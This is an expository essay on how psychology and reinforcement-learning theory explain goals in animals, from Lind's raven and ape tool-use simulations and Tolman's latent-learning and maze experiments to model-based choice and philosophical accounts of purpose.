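Pr(S→B) = exp(β v(S→B)) / Σ exp(β v(S→B′))

Pr(S→B) is the probability of doing B when the animal perceives S, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every available behaviour B′. β controls how much the animal explores. If β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and if β is large, it nearly always chooses the behaviour with the highest value.

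In this example, a raven can pick up a tool, carry it to an apparatus, and use it there to get food worth 6. Both learning rates are 0.2, all values start at zero, and acting carries no penalty. On the first trial, the raven reaches the apparatus with the tool, but the apparatus has no value yet, so the tool gains none. The food then raises the apparatus's value to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, the tool leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the tool's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, while the apparatus's value rises to 1.2 + 0.2 × (6 − 1.2) = 2.16. The last column below applies the choice rule, with β = 1, to a choice between taking the tool and taking one of three objects whose values are still zero.

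| Successful trials | Value of the apparatus | Value of the tool | Chance of taking the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 | 87% |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 99% |

In this chain, the value of *taking* the tool always equals the value of the tool, because both start at zero and move at the same rate towards the value of the apparatus. Nobody has ever fed the raven for picking up the tool, but it now does so nearly every time, without having to think of the food.

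### Apes with hooks, ravens with bottle caps

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool they couldn't use yet. According to Scientific American, the researchers first trained five animals of each species to get food from an apparatus, by inserting a tube in one task and using a hook to reach a bottle in another. In the test, the apparatus was out of reach, and the ape could choose between the right tool and three useless objects. It then went to a waiting room while the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later, or fourteen hours later in one experiment, the ape could return and use the tool if it had brought it back. The apes chose, carried and kept the right tools more often than would be expected by chance. In the third experiment, they succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus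 when they chose.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported a similar study of ravens in 2017. According to Lind's account, the birds had at least eight training trials in dropping a stone into an apparatus and 35 in handing a bottle cap to a person for food. They also had five minutes with the useless objects, when they could learn that those objects brought nothing. They then had to choose an object and wait 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In two of the experiments, they could instead choose a small piece of food and have it at once. The ravens usually passed it up for the stone or the bottle cap, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence of self-control.

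Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the steps of each study. The learning rates were 0.2, as in the example above, the good food was worth 6 and the small reward 2. Each behaviour started with a value of 1, and every action except doing nothing carried a small penalty. The overnight delays made little difference, because the values are long-term memories. Lind compares the ravens to a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket and still remembers how the next day.

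The simulated animals chose the useful object well above chance in both studies. They did better in the raven study than in the ape study, as the real animals did. Lind attributes this to the ravens' training, since they had more practice with the bottle cap than the apes had with their tools and had also learned that the other objects were useless. This matters for comparing the intelligence of species, because the model produced a difference between ravens and apes without assuming that either was more capable.

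The ravens' results also varied between experiments, and the simulation mostly reproduced this variation. The birds did slightly worse when the small reward was available and they had to wait to use the tool, but performed almost perfectly when they could use it at once. In the simulation, a raven that had to wait received food on only every second correct choice, when it got the object back and could use it. Without a delay, every correct choice could lead straight to food. However, the simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, and their performance dropped less with the bottle cap.

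The model explains self-control without assuming that the raven makes an effort to resist temptation. The raven gives up a small reward because the tool has become worth more. If we add a small reward worth 2 to the options in the table, a raven with 35 successful trials takes the tool about 97% of the time, compared with about 65% after only eight trials.

These results depend on conditioned reinforcement. Lind also ran the simulations with only the first equation and without w, which leaves a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning by association. Picking up the tool then leads only to the apparatus, which has no inborn value, so the value of picking up the tool never grows. The simulated animals never learned to prefer the useful object, and they increasingly took the small reward. Psychologists who say that an experiment "rules out associative learning" may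 therefore have ruled out only this simpler version.

### An experiment that did not fit

The simulation's worst match was with the fourth ape experiment, which Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning. New apes learned to use the hook as before, but in the test they were rewarded for bringing it back and never had to use it. If the apes in the other experiments had simply learned that carrying a hook leads to food, these apes should have learned it too. They brought the right tool back only 2 times out of 16, well below the simulated rate. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the successful apes in the other experiments had been planning.

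Lind objects that the connection between the hook and the reward was less clear in this experiment. In the third experiment, the apes got food immediately after using the hook, whereas in the fourth, a long time passed between picking it up and finding food, and nothing they did with it mattered. Two of the apes never attempted the problem. Lind adds that penalising useless actions more heavily would bring the simulation closer to the result. This is reasonable, but he suggested it after seeing the result, and a model with an adjustable penalty can be made to fit many results it failed to predict. On the other hand, the results of a few apes that mostly failed are weak evidence that other apes succeeded by planning.

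Both studies also rewarded correct choices throughout the tests, so the animals could keep learning during them. Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that performance can depend only on what an animal has already learned. He didn't compare the model with one that plans, and an animal that planned would also have picked the useful tool. His results therefore show only that these two experiments can't distinguish planning from the use of stored values.

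Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet this definition. But he writes that models of this kind "cannot simulate different outcomes mentally", and most people would call that kind of simulation planning. His ravens only compare the values of objects in front of them, so they can't compare several things they might do tomorrow before doing any of them.

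Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that birds do more than this. They accept that the role of association in the raven studies is still debated, and rely more on an experiment with New Caledonian crows. The crows had to take a tool to the right apparatus to get a second tool, then use that one to get food. They completed sequences of up to three steps, although each part of the problem was out of sight of the others.

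This is harder for Lind's model to explain, because his simulated animals respond to what they perceive. A high value for the first tool would make the crow pick it up, but the crow still wouldn't know which hidden apparatus to take it to. One could add a memory of where things are, but then the crow would be using knowledge of its surroundings as well as stored values. Bastos and Taylor also mention western scrub-jays, which store food where it is unlikely to be available the next morning, whether or not they are hungry when they store it. Lind leaves food-storing birds out of his claim. His model has no states such as hunger, and he thinks these birds may depend on inherited specialisations.

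He also cites computer programs that beat human masters at chess and Go as evidence of what associative learning can do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those programs combined learned values with a search through possible future moves, a form of model-based choice that Lind's simulated ravens lack.

### Can a reward express every goal?

So far the reward has been food, but researchers in reinforcement learning often make a broader claim. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued further that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social understanding. For example, to get as much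 food as possible, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A food reward might be enough to produce a clever squirrel even if no single number could express everything a person cares about. *Reward is enough* is mainly about how abilities arise. If maximising reward produced an animal that imagines future outcomes and chooses between them, the reward would explain why the animal can plan, but its plan would still help to explain what it does today. Whether trained machines come to seek the reward itself is a separate question.

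Critics of the reward hypothesis have worked out exactly what it assumes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw on a proof by Michael Bowling and others, published in 2023. If a goal is a ranking of possible outcomes, a reward that depends only on the current situation can express it if and only if the ranking satisfies five conditions:

- *Completeness:* for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
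- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence:* mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference:* roughly, putting the same experience before two futures shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor.

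Some goals seem to break these conditions. A person may think that neither happiness nor justice is better and that they aren't equally good, which violates completeness. Someone who cares about avoiding risk as well as the average result may violate independence. Abel and colleagues don't reject the reward hypothesis, but they think researchers should recognise what they give up when they write a goal as a reward.

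There are also simple goals that a reward can't express if it depends only on the present. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a theorem that, for any finite environment of the kind the paper considers, there is a way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward reproduces.

Suppose a rat alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever. We want it to press the same side in both rooms, but don't care which. Let a_L and a_R be the total reward it gets from always pressing left or right in the first room, and b_L and b_R the totals for the second. The acceptable policies are worth a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R. The unacceptable ones are worth a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't each be worth more than either unacceptable one.

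The obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on which lever the rat pressed last. This works, so the theorem limits one kind of reward but doesn't make rewards useless for expressing goals. Abel and Ho list richer alternatives, such as logical formulas about the order of events and small programs that compute a reward from what has happened. But each has drawbacks, and rewards that depend only on the present are popular largely because they make it much easier to calculate a good policy.

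Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, raise a different objection. The designer of a chess program decides in advance what counts as a position and how much a win is worth, but nobody does this for an animal. Amir and colleagues propose that an animal's goal determines which differences between situations it notices. For example, all routes to the park are equivalent if you only want to get there, but if you also want coffee, you have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. The same problem arises for Lind's simulations, where "tool", "apparatus" and "distractor" were separate stimuli from the start. A real raven first has to learn to divide the scene into useful categories, and its goals may affect how it does this.

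It is also unclear what reward corresponds to in an animal, and De Font-Reaulx identifies a problem with each of two answers. If reward is an inborn signal triggered by food, sex or injury, then people pursue science and love only as a means to more of those signals. If reward is instead getting whatever a person has come to want, then learning by reward can't easily explain how they came to want it. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they haven't yet had a worse experience from eating it. His proposal is a philosophical interpretation that still needs testing, but this change in desire is difficult to explain with models like Lind's, where a value changes only when the animal acts and experiences the consequences.

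### Is this still behaviourism?

Skinner would have disliked v and w. Nobody can observe them directly, and they come between an animal's history and its present behaviour, where he thought psychology needed no link. J. E. R. Staddon, whose work on pigeons produced the power law for choice, allows such links. His *theoretical behaviourism*, which began at Harvard in the early 1960s, adds internal states to Skinner's approach. These states needn't be thoughts or feelings. For Staddon, an internal state is a set of equivalent histories, meaning that an animal with any of them would behave in the same way from now on.

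The values in Lind's model fit this idea well. In the example above, the apparatus reached a value of 2.16 after two trials with food worth 6. For another raven, a single trial with food worth 10.8 would have produced the same value, because 0.2 × 10.8 = 2.16. If the two ravens were otherwise identical, the model would predict the same behaviour from both. The value summarises whatever in a raven's past still matters, so the raven doesn't need to remember the rest.

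Staddon's theory also resembles Lind's choice rule. Skinner had suggested that a response could be latent, with some probability of occurring, and would appear once its strength passed a threshold. Staddon replaced the threshold with competition between possible responses. Similarly, under Lind's rule, the chance that the raven picks up the tool depends on the value of everything else it could do.

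So a theory of stored values can count as psychological behaviourism, since a raven's values come entirely from its inborn valuations and what has happened to it. Abel and colleagues use the term "behaviourist view" for reinforcement-learning researchers' habit of concentrating on the environment and treating the agent as little more than a means of solving it. They point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

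But the theory changes what reinforcement is. Skinner's reinforcer was an event in the world, such as the arrival of a pellet. On the raven's second trial, picking up the tool gained value only because the raven had already stored a value for the apparatus. A raven without that stored value would have learned nothing from the same event. So we can't say what will reinforce an animal's behaviour without knowing its internal state, or enough of its history to calculate that state.

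The stored value is still not an internal goal. It reflects how good it is for the raven to have the tool but doesn't represent the food, so Lind's model contains less of a goal than Hull's account of a rat making small chewing movements. Like any model-free value, the stored value would stay the same if the raven lost its taste for the food while waiting, so the model predicts that the raven would pick the tool again.

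## The cognitive answer: animals act on expectations about outcomes

Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley, thought animals learned something more useful than the stored values of Lind's ravens. In his view, a rat learns what leads to what, and how it uses this knowledge depends on what it wants at the time. If so, a record of the rat's past rewards would leave out part of what it has learned.

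### A behaviourist who kept purpose

As a graduate student at Harvard, Tolman took a comparative psychology course that used a textbook by Watson. According to Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Tolman found Watson's behaviourism a relief from introspection, but disliked the way Watson treated each stimulus and each response as unrelated to any other. Tolman thought a rat running a maze must be learning its layout. In his 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he studied whole acts, such as going to the food box, and left muscle movements to physiology. He defined purpose by two things an observer can see, persistence and "docility", by which he meant teachableness. By that definition, even a *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, can have a purpose.

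Tolman and Skinner both studied whole acts, but Tolman included purpose and expectation in his explanations. He treated them as *intervening variables*, quantities that a theory places between stimulus and response and that the psychologist ties to things he can manipulate or measure.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish give the clearest example in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), where they try to define "this rat expects food at location L". Their first definition was that the rat, when hungry and put back on a path it was trained on, runs down it. They rejected this because a follower of Hull could accept it and simply say "response tendency" instead of "expectation". They therefore added a test in which the trained path is blocked and the rat is offered several new ones, one of which points straight at L. If the rat takes that path, it expects food at L.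 The definition still refers only to things an observer can see, but the two theories now make different predictions, since nobody has reinforced the rat for taking the new path.

Tolman and colleagues compared this kind of expectation to reading a sign that there is bread in the kitchen and believing it. Someone who isn't hungry does nothing about the bread but still expects it to be there, so the expectation can't consist in any single response.

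In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), Tolman compared the brain to a map control room, which works incoming signals into a tentative map of routes and surroundings that determines what the animal does. His opponents thought of it as a telephone exchange that connects incoming calls to outgoing ones. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disagrees with the many later writers who have read the article as Tolman's break with behaviourism. Tolman wrote it as a talk for a general audience, hardly mentioned maps again, and in 1959 still described his beliefs and expectancies as "merely an aid to thinking". Carroll, in *Purpose and Cognition*, credits him with showing that psychologists could study cognition within a behaviourist framework, which is compatible with either reading.

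If Delmore is right, Tolman may not have thought that his rats had maps in their heads. The experiments are a separate matter, and their quality varies considerably.

### Learning a maze for nothing

Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's, published the first important result in 1929. He ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time. Another found none for the first six days and was fed later in the home cage. On the seventh day these rats found food in the maze, and on the next run their errors dropped sharply.

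Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated this in 1930 over 22 days, using a longer maze with fourteen choice points. Three groups of hungry rats differed only in when they found food in the goal box: every day, never, or from day 11 onwards. The rats that always found food improved steadily, and those that never did improved only a little. Up to day 11, the third group performed much like the second. On day 12, after a single meal in the goal box, it did as well as the rats fed there every day, as the textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows.

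Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned something about the maze that didn't show in their behaviour until food gave them a use for it. *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* credits the experiment with separating what an animal has learned from what it does.

The speed of the change matters because a learner using the temporal-difference rule from Lind's simulations would pass value back only one choice point per run. With fourteen choice points and one run a day, the food would add no value to the first choice in the maze for two weeks. The rats needed one day. Some versions of the rule spread credit back along the entire run at once, but they would also credit the blind alleys the rat had entered on day 11.

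Followers of Hull had two replies. One was that the unfed rats were getting some reinforcement, because someone lifted them out of the maze at the end of each run and returned them to their home cages. The rats did improve slightly, and these small rewards might have built up habits too weak to notice.

The other reply changed the theory. In Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943), a response became a stronger habit only when it reduced a drive such as hunger. In his last book (1952), the size of the reward affected incentive, a separate quantity that multiplied with habit strength to produce behaviour, and no longer affected habit strength itself. Food on day 11 could then raise the incentive for existing habits, and performance would jump. Hull could use his anticipatory goal reaction to explain how incentive from the goal box affected behaviour at the start of the maze.

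This does explain the result, but in giving this explanation Hull conceded that food did little to build the habit and a great deal to determine whether the rat used it, which was most of what Tolman had been claiming. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tolman, Edward C*, behaviourists had accepted most of Tolman's findings by mid-century and revised many of their leading theories to fit them.

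Latent learning counts against the claim that nothing is learned without reinforcement. It counts less clearly against the claim that an animal's whole history explains its behaviour, because ten days of wandering around a maze are part of that history.

### A place or a turn

Suppose a rat always starts from the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the east arm. Its behaviour would look the same whether it had learned to turn right, as Hull would say, or to go to the place where the food is, as Tolman would.

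Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested whether rats learn more easily to go to a place or to make a particular turn. They started the rats from the north on some runs and from the south on others. For one group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn different ways to reach it. For the other group, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The first group learned much faster, and Tolman and colleagues concluded that going to a place was the simpler and more primitive disposition.

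Other laboratories soon got the opposite result. According to Goodman, the argument that followed lasted about a decade and ended without a winner. Which kind of learning comes faster depends on how much training the rats get, what they can see from the maze and how emotionally aroused they are. Hull's followers could also accept a good deal of place learning without giving up anything important, because a rat that learns to approach the window has learned to respond to a stimulus.

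Shortcuts looked like a better test, because the rat has to do something new. Tolman and colleagues trained 56 hungry rats to cross a round table, run through an alley and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again to reach food. By the end of the fourth day, each rat had made this trip only five times. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added straight paths radiating from the table, a layout called the *sunburst maze*. One of these, path 6, ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

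Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took path 6. If they had chosen at random among the twelve full-length paths, about four would have taken it. Only 9% took either of the two paths nearest the one they had learned, where we might expect habit to lead them. The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose, though, running around the table and trying the first foot or so of various paths.

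The rats may just have run towards a desk lamp. It was the only light in the room, stood six inches behind the food box during training, and was still there in the test. Tolman and colleagues replied that a rat drawn by the look of the light should have taken the paths on either side of path 6 almost as often, and only five rats did. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, because a rat heading for the lamp would have reason to prefer path 6, which led most directly there. Delmore makes the lamp his main example of how later accounts distorted Tolman's experiments by leaving out awkward details.

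The shortcut seems to depend on the lamp. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) had people explore a virtual maze of the same shape with nothing distinctive near the goal. The participants did not pick the most direct corridor. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* reports three more experiments on people in a virtual sunburst maze, this time with the light. Participants either followed the route they had learned or used the light as a beacon. Giving them distant landmarks or better cues about their own movement didn't help.

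In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and humans. Only 17% of the experiments showed shortcutting. In 32% the subjects favoured paths next to the trained route, and in 26% they had no preference.

So one of the most famous experiments in favour of cognitive maps is weak evidence for them. Taken literally, the 1946 definition would also imply that most of these subjects, including the people, didn't expect anything at the goal. More plausibly, the definition is too strict. A rat can know that the alley leads to food without knowing which direction the food is in, just as a passenger can know that the number 12 bus goes to the hospital without being able to point to it. The cognitive answer requires only the first kind of knowledge, and latent learning is better evidence for that than any shortcut.

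### Two systems in one brain

In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh returned to the dispute over whether rats learn places or turns. They trained rats to run from one arm of a cross maze to food in another, four times a day for two weeks. Twice, they started each rat from the opposite arm to see whether it would go to the old place or make the old turn. Just before these tests, they injected one of two brain regions with either salt water or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that briefly silenced the region.

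| Region silenced | Test after one week | Test after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Went to the old place | Made the old turn |
| Hippocampus | No preference | Made the old turn |
| Caudate nucleus | Went to the old place | Went to the old place |

With their brains working normally, the rats switched over a week from going to the place, as Tolman predicted, to repeating the turn, as Hull predicted. The most informative result, in the bottom right corner, is that inactivating the caudate nucleus after two weeks made the rats go to the place instead of turning. The habit of turning had taken control without erasing their knowledge of where the food was.

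Goodman finds the same division across many later studies, with place learning depending mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum, which includes part of the rat's caudate. Work on lever pressing suggests a similar division. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) argues that habits inhibit goal-directed action rather than replacing it, and that a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed action.

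However, a rat that runs to a particular place isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. It might run to the east arm out of habit, whether or not it still wants the food there. Packard and McGaugh showed that a rat's brain can hold two solutions to the same maze, but they didn't test whether either depended on the rat wanting the food.

### Buried in thought

In *The Psychology of Learning* (1935), Edwin Guthrie objected that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point. No maze result could answer this objection, because knowing that the left alley leads to food is compatible with going left, going right or sitting down. Guthrie's own theory did not have this gap, because it held that stimuli became attached directly to movements, so the sight of the alley produced the turn.

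Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, who reviewed Tolman's work in 1954, granted that his experiments embarrassed his rivals, but they also suspected that his talk of maps hid gaps in his theory. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, describes the cognitive camp as holding that an event's effect on behaviour depends on how the organism represents the event. The rest of the book is about how that representation leads to behaviour.

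Tolman had some of what he needed. His list of intervening variables included "valences", meaning how attractive or repellent things are to the animal, as well as expectancies. He lacked a definite rule for combining them. Model-based choice supplies one:

Value(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here, a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome, and U(o) is what the outcome is worth to the animal now. The sum runs over all the outcomes the action might have. The animal works out this sum for each action and takes the action with the highest value. P is what Tolman called an expectation. The animal learns it from experience of what leads to what, and can do so without any reward. U can change within minutes, for example when the animal eats.

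In another 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik used a maze that shows what the rule adds. Three paths lead from a start box to food. The short and medium paths share a final stretch, and the long path goes around that stretch.

Let's give this some numbers. Food is worth 10 to a hungry rat, and the effort of running costs 1 on the short path, 2 on the medium and 4 on the long. Food by these routes is therefore worth 9, 8 and 6. Finding the way blocked is worth −1. From experience, the rat puts the chance of any path being open at 90%. The values are:

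- Short: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.0
- Medium: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 7.1
- Long: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 5.3

The rat takes the short path until one day it runs into a block on the shared stretch and returns to the start. It knows that the medium path uses the same stretch, so the chance of reaching food falls to zero for both paths, and each is now worth −1. The long path is still worth 5.3, so the rat takes it at once, skipping the medium path without ever having had a bad experience there.

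A model-free learner starts with the same three numbers, but doesn't know how it would get from them to the layout of the maze. It can only lower the value of the path it has just tried. If its learning rate is 0.2 and it always takes the path with the highest value, this is what happens:

| Blocked run | Path tried | Short | Medium | Long | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.3 | Medium |
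| 2 | Medium | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | Short |
| 3 | Short | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.3 | Long |

The learner runs into the same block four times before trying the long path. A higher learning rate would reduce the number of collisions, but no learning rate would let it rule out the medium path after failing on the short one. Tolman and Honzik reported that most of their rats went straight to the long path.

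The rule also explains why a rat might do nothing. If the rat has just eaten its fill and food is worth zero, the effort makes the value of all three paths negative, so the best choice is to stay in the start box. The rule explains latent learning too. For ten days the rats learned where each turn led, but nothing at the end was worth hurrying for. On day 11 the goal box became more valuable, which raised the value of every correct turn at once, because the rat calculates those values when it needs them.

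So Guthrie's objection has an answer, but the psychologist must estimate the probabilities and the worths separately, for instance by measuring how hard a hungry rat will work for the same food somewhere else. If he chooses them after seeing what the rat did, the formula will fit anything. Animals probably don't go through every possible action in this way, either. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* puts more weight on associations that run in the other direction, from outcomes to actions. The animal first settles on an outcome, and the thought of that outcome calls up whatever action has produced it, so the animal could use what it knows without comparing every alley.

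Model-based choice is a standard method in formal reinforcement learning, so the cognitive answer and the reinforcement-learning answer overlap here. Both allow for an animal that stores values and also knows what leads to what. They conflict with Lind's simpler claim that stored values would be enough.

### Belief and desire, with tests attached

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson gave the modern version of Tolman's view in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). We ordinarily explain an action by a belief and a desire. For example, we say that someone went to the kitchen because she believed there was bread there and wanted some. Heyes and Dickinson proposed to apply such explanations to animals as literal claims about causes. On their account, an animal's action is intentional if it results from a belief that the action brings about some outcome and a desire for that outcome. These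 are the two conditions of goal-directed action in the strict sense. Bouton describes a rat at a lever in nearly the same terms. He says it has learned that pressing produces the pellet, and it presses if it values the pellet.

A belief of this kind has to be about what the *action* does. Heyes and Dickinson discussed an experiment in which Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved when they did. When a chick walked towards the bowl, it moved away twice as fast as the chick. When the chick walked away, the bowl followed and caught up. The chicks kept chasing the bowl even though they had to walk away from it to eat.

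The hungry chick kept running towards its food even when running took it further away. If it ran because it believed that running would get it to the food, it should have stopped. Running to food looks purposeful, but it may be something chicks do whenever they see food, whatever the result. Alternatively, the chick could have the belief and be slow to give it up, because walking towards things had always brought them closer before. The experiment can't rule this out, but it suggests that running in a maze is poor evidence of belief, because most of what a rat does in a maze is approach. Pressing a lever is better evidence, since rats have no inborn tendency to get food that way and the experimenter can reverse or remove the effect of pressing. This is one reason why researchers went back from mazes to Skinner's box, where they test for desire by devaluing the food.

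Watson rejected words like "belief" and "desire", but each now has a test that an animal can fail, and some animals do fail. So Skinner's complaint that inner causes are circular has less force here than it did against the absent-minded professor. Heyes and Dickinson's experiments don't depend on whether a rat that passes both tests has a belief in the full human sense.

### Which system gets to act

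If an animal can both plan and follow habits, something has to determine which controls a given action. In an influential 2005 proposal, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan identified habits with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based choice. They suggested that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimates are and acts on the more certain ones.

Planning and stored values are uncertain for different reasons. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because a single trip down an alley shows where it leads, and the animal can combine that fact with everything else it knows. But each step of the planning calculation may introduce error, which more experience doesn't remove. Stored values need a lot of experience, because each one is built on other estimates that are still changing. Once the values settle, little uncertainty remains.

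A made-up example shows how control can pass from planning to habit while the reward and the action stay the same. Suppose that after n trials the uncertainty of the planned value is 4/n + 1, where the 1 is the error from calculating, and the uncertainty of the stored value is 20/n. After 4 trials these are 2 and 5, so the animal plans. After 16 trials both are 1.25. After 40 they are 1.1 and 0.5, so the animal acts from habit.

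This explains why rats tend to plan early and form habits later, including the change Packard and McGaugh saw in their maze. It also implies that some habits should take longer to form than others. An action close to the reward, such as going to the food tray, needs only a short calculation, so planning should control it for longer than it controls a lever press earlier in the sequence. A complicated task, with several actions and several kinds of food, should also delay habits, because the stored values take longer to settle. Daw, Niv and Dayan showed that their model reproduced both patterns from existing experiments with rats. Those results were already known, so they support the model less than a successful prediction would have.

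Bouton offers a rival explanation for why actions become habits. He suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once cues in the environment reliably predict the reward, and that an action becomes a habit when the animal stops attending to it. His rats stayed goal-directed through very long training as long as they couldn't be sure that a signal meant food. Daw's proposal would need some adjustment to cover this, because it depends on how uncertain the animal is about an action's value, and an animal can be certain that an action is rewarded exactly half the time.

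## The interpretive answer: a goal is a pattern in behaviour

Defenders of the interpretive answer think that having a goal consists in how one behaves across many circumstances, much as being generous does. On their view, a goal need not be a state inside anything, whereas stored values and expectations are states inside the animal. They still think that goals are real and that we can explain actions by citing them, but they disagree about what kind of pattern a goal is. We can compare their views using a thermostat set to 20°C and a woman called Ana, who is trying to save £12,000 in a year towards a house.

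### Steering by the error

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the earliest version of this answer to an anti-aircraft device that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. The device had to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived. The two men then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on a definition of purpose that would cover both animals and machines.

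In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called an action purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the actor reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock doesn't, even though its maker had a purpose, because it moves towards no final condition.

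They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the error, the difference between the present state and the goal. If the room is at 17°C, the thermostat's error is 3 degrees and the boiler runs until the error reaches zero. Engineers call this negative feedback. Ana behaves similarly if she finds after six months that she has £5,200 instead of £6,000, and spends less until she has made up the £800. A bank's standing order that moves £1,000 into her savings every month doesn't respond to a shortfall, so it involves no feedback.

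This account avoids Skinner's objection that a future event can't cause a present action, because the error exists now. Rosenblueth and colleagues agreed that putting causes after their effects had discredited talk of purpose, but thought scientists had been wrong to discard purpose altogether. They also used their idea to suggest why patients with damage to the cerebellum swing their hand more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouth. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way, so they proposed that the cerebellum controls the feedback in voluntary movement.

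It is less clear that they kept goals out of the actor. They called their method behaviouristic because it ignored an object's internal structure, yet they also called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". The error also has to be calculated from some figure, which in the thermostat is the setting on the dial. Ana's house may never be built, so it can't send her signals, and she must compare her balance with a figure she remembers or has written down.

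### Dispositions, requirements and long patterns

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compared mental states to dispositions such as brittleness. When a stone breaks a window, calling the glass brittle means that it breaks easily, and doesn't name a second cause. On this view, Ana's goal is her tendency to bank her bonuses, turn down holidays and move her money when another bank pays more interest. If we say she refused a holiday because she is saving, we are explaining the refusal as part of this pattern. The thermostat also has a disposition, but it can show it in only one way.

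A natural objection is that glass is brittle because of its molecular structure, and Ana presumably saves because of something in her brain. Ryle could accept this and still deny that we mean what is in her brain when we say that she wants a house.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor wanted goals to figure in scientific laws. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he argued that we explain an action by a goal when it happens because the situation requires it for that goal. The law has roughly this form:

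If action B is required to bring about G, then B occurs.

Nothing in the law is hidden, since an observer can often work out what a situation requires. The law's predictions can also fail. If Ana's rent rises by £100 a month, the law predicts that she will save elsewhere, because she now has to. Taylor added that the law depends on what the situation, as the person sees it, requires.

Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether such laws are basic. The thermostat's behaviour fits one, but an engineer can derive that law from the wiring. Taylor doubted that anyone would derive the laws of human action this way, and cited as evidence the difficulties that stimulus–response theorists had with rats in mazes. But their failure doesn't show that every mechanical explanation must fail, and model-based choice is a mechanism that produces the kind of behaviour his law describes.

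Starting in the early 1990s, the American psychologist Howard Rachlin developed a view he called teleological behaviourism. He held that Ana's wanting to save is simply her pattern of saving over months or years. Where Skinner would explain today's deposit by the consequences of earlier ones, Rachlin explained it by the longer pattern it belongs to, and left the mechanism inside Ana to physiologists.

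A single act often doesn't reveal its purpose. A deposit could be part of saving for a house or of hiding money from a creditor. Block, a philosopher and critic of behaviourism, points out that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to get ants off. He attributes the difference to the mental cause of the movements, whereas Rachlin would attribute it to what the person does before and afterwards.

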